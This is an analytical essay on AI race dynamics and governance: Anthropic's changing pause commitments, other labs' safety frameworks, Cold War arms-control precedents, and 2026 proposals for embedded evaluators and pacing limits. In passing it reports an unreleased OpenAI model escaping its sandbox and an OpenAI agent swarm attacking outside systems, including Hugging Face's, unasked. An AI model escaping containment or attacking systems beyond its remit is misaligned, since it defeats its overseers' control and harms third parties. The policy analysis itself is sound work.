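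Specialists read this evidence differently. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University argued in 2025 that China is pursuing AGI by its own route, putting AI to work throughout the city of Wuhan so that it can learn from the real world. If so, plans that look like industrial policy may also be a path to AGI, and anyone looking only for giant language models could miss it, as analysts missed Iraq's calutrons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites several scholars who reject the idea of an AI arms race, among them Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls it "the most dangerous fiction". Abiri himself argues that politicians and companies in both America and China cite the foreign threat as a reason to avoid regulation at home.

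Arbel and Tokson argue instead that AI development has no finish line, that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last, and that treating AI as a race may create one. These are reasons to think that racing gains America little even if China is racing too, but they are little evidence of what China intends. A claim can also be true even if companies profit from it. The Air Force had an interest in believing in Soviet missiles, and the Soviets did build hundreds of ICBMs later in the 1960s.

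Some Chinese companies probably want to build superintelligence, and the government probably wants to lead in AI and spread it through the economy. This is not evidence of a secret state programme, but it doesn't rule one out. The Bulletin wrote in 2022 that America should not panic, since it and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. Chinese models have since come much closer to American ones, and the Soviet atomic test of 1949, which came sooner than America expected, is a warning against assuming that a country with fewer resources must be slow.

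Knowing what a state programme would change would help outsiders detect one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese companies still let anyone download some of their best models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's comparison of December 2026. There would be reason for alarm if they all stopped at once, or if the state began taking chips from them. Their current openness is only weak evidence against a secret state programme, because a separate team could learn from the same published work.

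Chinese officials have to make the same kind of estimate about America, and they have more evidence. Leading American politicians say openly that they are racing, and American companies announce enormous investments. A Chinese government that had no superintelligence programme could reasonably conclude that it needed one.

York's advice to wait for evidence is harder to follow in AI than it was with the hydrogen bomb. In 1953 America could use aircraft to collect debris from a Soviet test and learn within days roughly what had exploded. A dangerous advance in AI would leave no such trace, so America would have to decide beforehand what less certain evidence would be enough to act on.

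## What do AI companies promise when competitors may not hold back?

Leading AI companies have tried to decide in advance when danger would make them stop. Their published safety policies list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require, and several allow for what competitors do. A company can rarely see inside a competitor's laboratory, so it matters a lot what its policy requires when it has no evidence of whether the competitor is holding back. Anthropic reversed its position on this question in February 2026.

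### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to guard against disasters that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The one narrow exception was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

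Version 2, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would also put serious effort into persuading the American government to regulate. The company placed this clause in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

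The main text supported that reading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It set two thresholds for AI that does AI research. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from models with the wrong goals to acceptable levels. If a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic would also need at least enough security to stop a foreign state from stealing it.

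Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but added that deciding whether a model had crossed it increasingly required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It split its old commitments into modest plans that it would follow whatever others did and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it would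 not promise to follow alone.

This is a good argument against a long pause but a weaker one against a short pause, because a developer that resumes before its competitors catch up keeps its lead. In Gan's model, a leading country that paused alone for a year greatly reduced the risk. A single company has less time than a country, but that is a reason to limit how long it would wait rather than to drop the promise. Anthropic's best reply is that some of the safeguards it had promised would take far longer than any lead lasts. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, thinks the highest of RAND's five levels of security is not currently achievable.

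The new version also changed Anthropic's starting point. As Williams and Freund point out, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had nothing similar. Now it starts from weaker ones and will add stronger ones only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead, though it has kept the safeguards it already had, such as filters that block help with biological weapons. So when Anthropic cannot see what its competitors are doing, the stricter requirements do not take effect, whereas under the old policy they would have stayed in force.

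### The three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Its Appendix A describes three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour creates an obligation. Two involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automated research and development (R&D).

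Anthropic would meet this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet it if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI was doing the research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if more chips and better algorithms normally multiplied a developer's effective computing power by nine in a year, they would have to multiply it by about 81.

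In one scenario, Anthropic has built a highly capable model or is about to, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This obligation ends if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead.

In another case, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then do at least as much as those competitors to reduce risk, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.

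In the remaining scenario, there is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better version of a single safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. The company will then make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Both scenarios that require a delay therefore depend on knowing what competitors are doing. To establish that it is ahead, Anthropic has to show that no competitor has a comparable model or will soon have one, much as American analysts once had to show that there were no Soviet missiles at sites they had not photographed. If it had five competitors and wanted to be 90 percent sure that none was close, it would need to be about 98 percent sure about each, assuming that their chances were independent.

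If Anthropic lacks this evidence, neither scenario applies and the policy requires no delay. This is true whether Anthropic knows a competitor to be reckless or knows nothing about it.

This could lead two careful companies to race each other. Suppose both are about to build highly capable models under Anthropic's present policy, and each would delay if it knew the other was being careful. Neither can see the other's safeguards, so neither has strong evidence that the other is being careful, and both go ahead. Under version 2 of the policy, both would have waited, because neither could show that the other lacked safeguards. But a reckless competitor that hid its work well enough could then have kept Anthropic waiting until Anthropic lost its lead.

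Anthropic can also end a delay more easily than it can begin one. A delay based on its lead starts only with clear evidence, but stops as soon as the company no longer believes it is far ahead. A rumour of a competitor's breakthrough might be enough to change that belief.

Anthropic can still pause when the policy doesn't require it to. It made this explicit in version 3.1, in April, after readers had found version 3.0 unclear. In the July text, Anthropic goes slightly further, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three scenarios. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment, so outsiders could hardly ever show that it had broken its word.

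Anthropic must explain its decisions and publish a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also cover the benefits of going ahead and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Such a report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent interests other than those of shareholders.

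These extra duties apply only if Anthropic itself judges the risk to be high. If it decides the risk is low, it can go ahead without publishing any comparison with its competitors. It can also remove trade secrets from the public version if it discloses each removal.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-R&D threshold. Zinner explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold also covers how fast a whole series of models improves.

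The distinction matters because Appendix A requires a highly capable model that exists or is imminent. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, so it could have met the threshold without yet having a model that counts. However, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

Even if such a model was imminent, Anthropic probably had no obligation to delay. The leading American companies are so close together that there could hardly be clear evidence that no competitor would soon build one. There was also no strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk. OpenAI, the most obvious competitor, had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, which suggests it could not have made a strong argument for safety at the time.

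The threshold did bring other obligations into play, and Anthropic had planned to meet them regardless of competitors:

- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft;
- carry out ambitious research on security;
- test its models' goals and behaviour systematically;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

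If a risk report on a highly capable model omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must also give the full text to an independent reviewer.

None of this requires Anthropic to stop, though version 2.2 might have. Its higher research threshold was "dramatic acceleration", and Williams and Freund say Anthropic had interpreted this as fitting two years of progress into one. That is close to the present definition, but version 2.2 also required security against theft by states at that threshold. Version 3.4 only recommends this level of security to the industry. The footnote on competitors might have released Anthropic from the old requirement too, but the company would have had to point to a developer that was passing the threshold with weaker safeguards.

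In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining. StanislavKrym quotes him as explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Such a shortfall would oblige the company to delay if it were clearly in the lead, but Amodei presented the decision as proactive, not as required by the policy.

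*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The length of the delay therefore depends on Anthropic's own progress, which it can measure, rather than on competitors it cannot see. The company has found it easier to pause on these terms than on those in Appendix A. It has not promised to pause again, but it plans a policy on the pace of development by mid-January, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

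### What other companies promise

Eleven other companies had followed Anthropic with similar policies by early 2026. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI had already promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company could set for itself. The commitments made no exception for cases where competitors did not hold back, but several of the companies have since written such exceptions into their own policies.

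OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower the safeguards it required if another developer built or released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that this had happened. OpenAI also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If OpenAI could not confirm what the other developer had done, its requirements stayed the same.

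Two companies that both followed this rule could not push each other into ever weaker safeguards, because each would have to remain the more careful of the two. The rule was less effective against secrecy. A competitor with a dangerous model it kept hidden would gain on OpenAI while OpenAI kept its full safeguards. OpenAI could then rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did with its own.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Whether the company followed its own framework might depend on whether others did something similar. It did not specify how much evidence of others' behavior it would need, so this condition could justify almost any decision when competitors were hard to observe.

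Meta and Microsoft avoided most of this difficulty by comparing their models with what was already available. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. In its own framework from the same month, Microsoft promised to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, and it measured how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. A competitor's public release might therefore loosen these limits, but a secret model would not. Both promises were probably easier to make than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because neither company was at the frontier. xAI's framework of August 2025 relied mainly on its own models' test results, such as how often they answered dangerous requests.

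Chinese policies gave outsiders less to rely on. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency, but these did not specify when a company should stop. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI went further with a framework that included red lines beyond which a developer should suspend deployment or development. If a Chinese company were close to a highly capable model, documents like these would hardly give Anthropic the strong evidence that Appendix A requires.

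| Policy | What triggers the clause | Evidence required | If the evidence is missing | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | Competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | That it "will pass" or is on track to | Safeguards stay | Make the case for regulation to the US government |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Clear | No delay required | Comparison with competitors, if it judges industry risk high and relies on their risks to go ahead |
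| Anthropic, version 3.4: careful competitors | All competitors at this level can argue that they have contained the risk | Strong | No delay required | The same |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: better safeguard elsewhere | Competitor has a much better safeguard at similar cost | Strong | No duty to match it | The same |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Competitor has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Safeguards stay | Announce the change and show that its own safeguards are still stronger |
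| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar measures | Not specified | Unclear | None tied to this clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Its own assessment, against existing tools | Limit stays | None tied to competitors |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Company cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Its own assessment, against existing tools | Limit stays | None tied to competitors |

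The table makes Anthropic look less careful than the others, which is partly unfair because its clauses mostly add obligations to safeguards it keeps in any case, whereas OpenAI's clause takes safeguards away. But of these policies, Anthropic's is the clearest example of a duty to delay that no longer applies when the company doesn't know what its competitors are doing.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

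In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to The Next Web, the organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and the coalition accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, and some of their objections are still persuasive. The promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. A risk report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and then explains why it is going ahead would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports that Anthropic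 introduced to compensate.

They still came to prefer the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the footnote gave it a way to avoid doing so. In their view, the company could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the footnote, or dropped the promise and explained why. They think using the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The company itself says the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could have forced it to pause.

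The November determination gives this last argument some support. Once crossing the threshold no longer risked triggering a pause, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, before it thought any released model had crossed it. But it did so in a securities filing, where misleading investors can be illegal, and five days after METR had published its doubts, so the new policy may not explain the declaration. It is also easier for a company to admit to crossing a threshold when doing so has few consequences.

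The commenter RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym, uses hypothetical odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Stopping would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

This holds for a permanent stop, after which someone else is certain to get there first. Whether a pause is better than continuing depends on how likely Anthropic is to be overtaken. If the extra safety work raised the chance of success from 80 to 90 percent when Anthropic still finished first, and the chance was 60 percent when it was overtaken, pausing would be better as long as the chance of being overtaken was less than one in three. At one in three, the overall chance of success would be 80 percent, the same as without a pause. All these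 numbers are guesses, but a pause much shorter than the company's lead would probably be the better choice, and a pause of several years would not.

Amodei makes one promise that does not depend on competitors. In his November essay, he writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But outsiders cannot observe what Anthropic's leaders believe, and the promise would take effect only if those leaders reached a conclusion that would end their business. Mowshowitz's mixed verdict on the company's record is a good reason to want a more definite promise.

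### Making a condition work without seeing competitors

A company could promise to pause for a fixed time whenever it crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors are doing. The pause would have to be shorter than the time competitors need to catch up. In Gan's model, an equally equipped rival three months behind catches up in about two and a half months, so a six-week pause would end about a month before then. The company would need a rough estimate of its lead, but not proof that no competitor was close. Anthropic's current delay is about six weeks, and investors did not seem to mind. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

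Six weeks may not be long enough to make a model safe, so the company would also need a rule for extending the pause. Evidence about competitors would be useful for that rule, but someone outside the company should gather it. METR has already examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one of its reports, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Amodei describes it, encourages AI companies across the industry to accept evaluators with extensive access. An evaluator working inside several companies could tell each one whether any of the others had crossed the threshold, without revealing how. Anthropic could then promise to extend its pause unless the evaluator reported that a competitor had crossed the threshold or was about to. If the evaluator could not tell, the pause would continue until the next fixed date.

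This would not work for a Chinese company or a secret state project that no evaluator could enter. The condition would have to name the competitors it covered, and the company would have to cap the length of the pause to limit the risk from those it left out. A promise that covers four American companies is narrower than one that covers "all competitors" but more likely to take effect.

A company should apply the same standard of evidence to ending a pause as to starting one, and someone other than the chief executive should decide whether it has met that standard. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on whether to proceed, but the board and the Trust must approve when risks from competitors' systems are a major part of the case for proceeding.

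Finally, the company must not be able to cancel the promise when it becomes burdensome. In February Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using the footnote about reckless competitors, whose condition, by its own account, had not been met. It can still change the policy with only the approval of its board, in consultation with the Trust, and may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If changes that weakened the policy took effect only after six months, the company would have to complete any shorter pause it had already triggered.

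A voluntary policy would still depend on the company wanting to protect its reputation. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Afterimage, doubts that Amodei would fake a pause now, because he would lose people's trust for very little gain. Afterimage is less sure about the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain could be enormous. A company that wanted others to believe its promise in those months would have to start well beforehand, by letting evaluators in and giving up the power to change its policy overnight.

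## Does going first lead rivals to follow?

An actor loses much less by restraining itself if its rivals respond with restraint of their own. People who favour going first hope that it will calm a frightened rival, or set a standard that staff, customers and voters then demand of everyone. The United States ignored the Soviet Union's attempt at this in 1985, but the Soviet Union reciprocated within days when the United States went first in 1991. Anthropic has been trying this approach since September 2026.

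### Small steps and costly signals

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse an arms race without waiting for a treaty. One country would announce a small concession in advance, invite its rival to reciprocate, and carry out the concession on schedule whatever the rival said. The concessions had to be easy to check, and none could weaken the country's ability to retaliate. If the rival reciprocated, the next concession could be larger. If the rival took advantage, the country would resist that move and then try again. Osgood expected a suspicious rival to dismiss the first few concessions as tricks, so he wanted the country to keep making them for a while even if the rival did not reciprocate.

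President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that America would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed his speech in full, and within two months the American and Soviet governments had agreed to set up a hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. But they had already been negotiating both, so the speech probably sped up the agreements more than it caused them.

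In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd distinguishes states that prefer mutual cooperation from states that would rather exploit a cooperative partner. He argues that a unilateral step reassures a rival only if a state planning to exploit that rival would be unlikely to take it. The step must be big enough to deter a state that is only pretending to be cooperative, but not so big that a cooperative state is afraid to take it.

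In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised to cut his forces by 500,000 troops and to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government that wanted only to defend itself could spare those divisions, but one planning to invade Western Europe would have needed them. Western governments could watch the divisions leave by satellite.

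A step toward restraint shows that an actor is honest only if a pretender would lose more by taking it. Suppose both get a payoff of 2 from a race, while the honest actor gets 4 from mutual restraint and the pretender gets 5 from advancing alone. If a step wins the rival's trust, the honest actor gains 2 and the pretender gains 3. Spending money therefore cannot distinguish them, because any sum large enough to deter the pretender would also deter the honest actor. A step that lowers the honest actor's payoff by 1 and the pretender's by 4 can, since only the honest actor would still gain from taking it.

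If nobody can observe a step, anyone can announce it without taking it. A rival therefore learns something from an announced pause only if outsiders would have had a fair chance of exposing a false one.

Even then, a rival can expect to gain by lying unless exposure carries a penalty of its own. The pretender in the example gains 3 if its lie goes undetected, and if outsiders expose it, it ends up in the race it would have had anyway. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the penalty would have to be more than 3 for lying to leave it worse off on average.

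### The nuclear initiatives of 1991–92

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, roughly 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar promises and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. When Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, Boris Yeltsin answered the next day. By a common estimate, the promises covered about 17,000 short-range weapons, most of them Soviet. The two countries had spent nine years negotiating the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed in July 1991.

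Moscow had its own reasons to agree. A failed coup had shaken Gorbachev's government in August 1991, and many of the Soviet weapons were in republics that were about to become independent. Both governments wanted those weapons moved back to Russia, which was done by May 1992. The American weapons had also lost most of their purpose, since after German reunification, shells fired eastward from the old border would have landed in an allied country. Even an aggressive America would have had little use for them, so giving them up was a weak signal by Kydd's test, but it was enough because both sides already wanted the result.

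Neither government had the right to inspect the other's weapons or to know how many there were. In 2000 Russia reported that it had taken the weapons off its ships and nearly finished destroying its ground-launched warheads. Four years later Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, voiced considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its promises. Russia replied that the promises had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. American officials have since estimated that Russia still has 1,000 to 2,000 short-range warheads. This estimate doesn't prove a violation, because the promises let Russia keep some types and store others. Without inspections or agreed numbers, nobody outside Russia can settle the dispute.

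### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

An earlier offer by Gorbachev was less successful. On 29 July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if America also stopped. America kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times anyway, much as Osgood would have advised. America carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own on 26 February 1987, after more than 18 months.

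America could see that the Soviets had stopped testing nuclear weapons. Seismometers abroad could pick up all but the smallest explosions, and in July 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists working with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration still argued that it could not verify a ban well enough. It pointed out that the Soviets had suddenly resumed testing in 1961, and that they had finished a busy series of tests just before this pause. The second point was reasonable, since a country only pretending to show restraint could also have paused easily after finishing its tests.

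But the administration also wanted to conduct nuclear tests regardless of what the Soviets did, both to check old warheads and to develop new weapons, including an X-ray laser for missile defence. Those preferences made the game a prisoners' dilemma, so more reassurance would not have changed the administration's choice.

Gorbachev's moratorium won over part of Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop all but the smallest American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviets did the same, but it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. In 1992 Congress passed a nine-month moratorium against President Bush's wishes. Gorbachev's offer of October 1991 had been much like his offer of 1985, but by the time Congress acted, the Soviet Union had collapsed and America had little need for new warheads.

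### Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, staff at several AI companies also called for a slowdown. In an open letter, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, which they said the world currently "lacks" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. In January he had still considered a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more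 capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
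3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. This partly fits what Osgood proposed, since the step was small, announced in advance and not conditional on a response. But Anthropic mainly asked governments to compel its rivals, rather than inviting them to respond as Osgood wanted.

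The second step could violate competition law, which generally forbids companies from agreeing to produce less. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like a cartel. The companies have asked for an exemption, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

For the third step, Amodei limits how much democracies should slow down without China. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes it, they can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese projects, because China could pull ahead if they slowed by more.

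That limit leaves no room for error. If America were six months ahead and slowed by a total of six months, it would finish level with China. If the lead were really four months, America would finish two months behind. A government that could not see China's progress would have to set the length of its slowdown by taking a low estimate of the lead and subtracting the time it would need to detect a secret advance and respond.

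### What Anthropic did in November

Eleven weeks passed before Anthropic announced anything that would slow its own development. On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei outlined a law with five main elements, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Testers from the government or licensed firms could block training and release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

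Anthropic began applying parts of this to itself, and Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The table lists these and related promises alongside what has happened and what outsiders can confirm.

| Step | What the promise is | Position in early December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Ongoing access like an employee's | Work with evaluators has begun | What the evaluators publish |
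| Waiting period | No use of a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training | Adopted as an experiment | Nothing directly |
| Delay to the next model | No pretraining before January | Under way, according to Anthropic | Very little |
| Pause in general releases | No new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Under way | Whether a new model is on sale |
| Staff transfers | More than 100 more technical staff to safety and security | Dozens moved earlier, the rest moving | Mostly what staff say |
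| Pace framework | Publication by 15 January 2027, or an explanation | Not yet due | Whether either appears |
| White House Accord | Four layers of controls and audits at each company | Six executives have signed | Audit results, if companies publish them |
| US–China hotline | Reports of AI incidents | The White House has announced it | Only what the governments disclose |

By Kydd's test, embedded evaluators are the most convincing of these steps, because they would inconvenience a company that planned to race in secret much more than an honest one. A company planning to race could expel them first, but that would be a warning. The 14-day wait is weaker evidence, because a dishonest company could announce it and then ignore it. The release pause is easier to check but does not limit internal use.

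The six-week delay is in between. An honest company loses some of its lead by delaying, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay is real. If investors reward the announcement, as the rise in Anthropic's shares suggests, a company only pretending to hold back has a reason to announce a delay too. The transfers may be a stronger sign because they include several of Anthropic's most senior capability leads, whom a company secretly trying to go faster would want to keep where they were.

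Amodei would accept tighter limits if they also bound his competitors. He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted on its own. A company in a trust dilemma would behave this way, but a company that did not expect such a law to pass could make the same proposal without giving anything up.

### Can embedded evaluators be independent?

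In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of Anthropic's evaluators to bank supervisors, who have power because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic's evaluators would work beside employees who earn far more, and would eventually apply for jobs there. If they received similar salaries instead, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic. To Karpf this looks more like Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

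The problem of money and careers is real, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is some evidence against the gloomiest version of it.

Anthropic has partly conceded Karpf's point. According to EconoTimes, it aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 for government support of embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. If a government paid the evaluators and could punish a company for dismissing them, much of Karpf's objection would no longer apply. The access would also be harder to withdraw, which would make it a better signal.

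### How competitors and governments responded

Parekh writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all said yes within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of them their chips, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. But saying yes doesn't commit a company to slowing down, and a competitor that hoped Anthropic would slow down alone would have had good reason to say it.

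The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause with staff, to be coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI was also so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

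- controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, though an auditor need not have an employee's access. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI, and the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the Accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Those failures probably mattered more than Amodei's example.

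The same month, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Amodei applauds this in a footnote. A hotline could help if an AI system escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other. A government that promptly reported an embarrassing accident might also earn some trust. But the hotline doesn't oblige either country to slow down, and neither would use it to disclose a covert programme.

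### OpenAI's counter-offer

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made his own proposal. He suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

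Each company measures its own models, which makes the scores hard to compare or check. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers its score per token. If one developer's model scores 0.90 on a text, an equally good model whose developer divides the text into 30 percent more tokens scores 0.69 and seems to have reached the dangerous range already. Scoring per character would solve this problem, but the companies also test on different private code, so rivals cannot repeat each other's tests.

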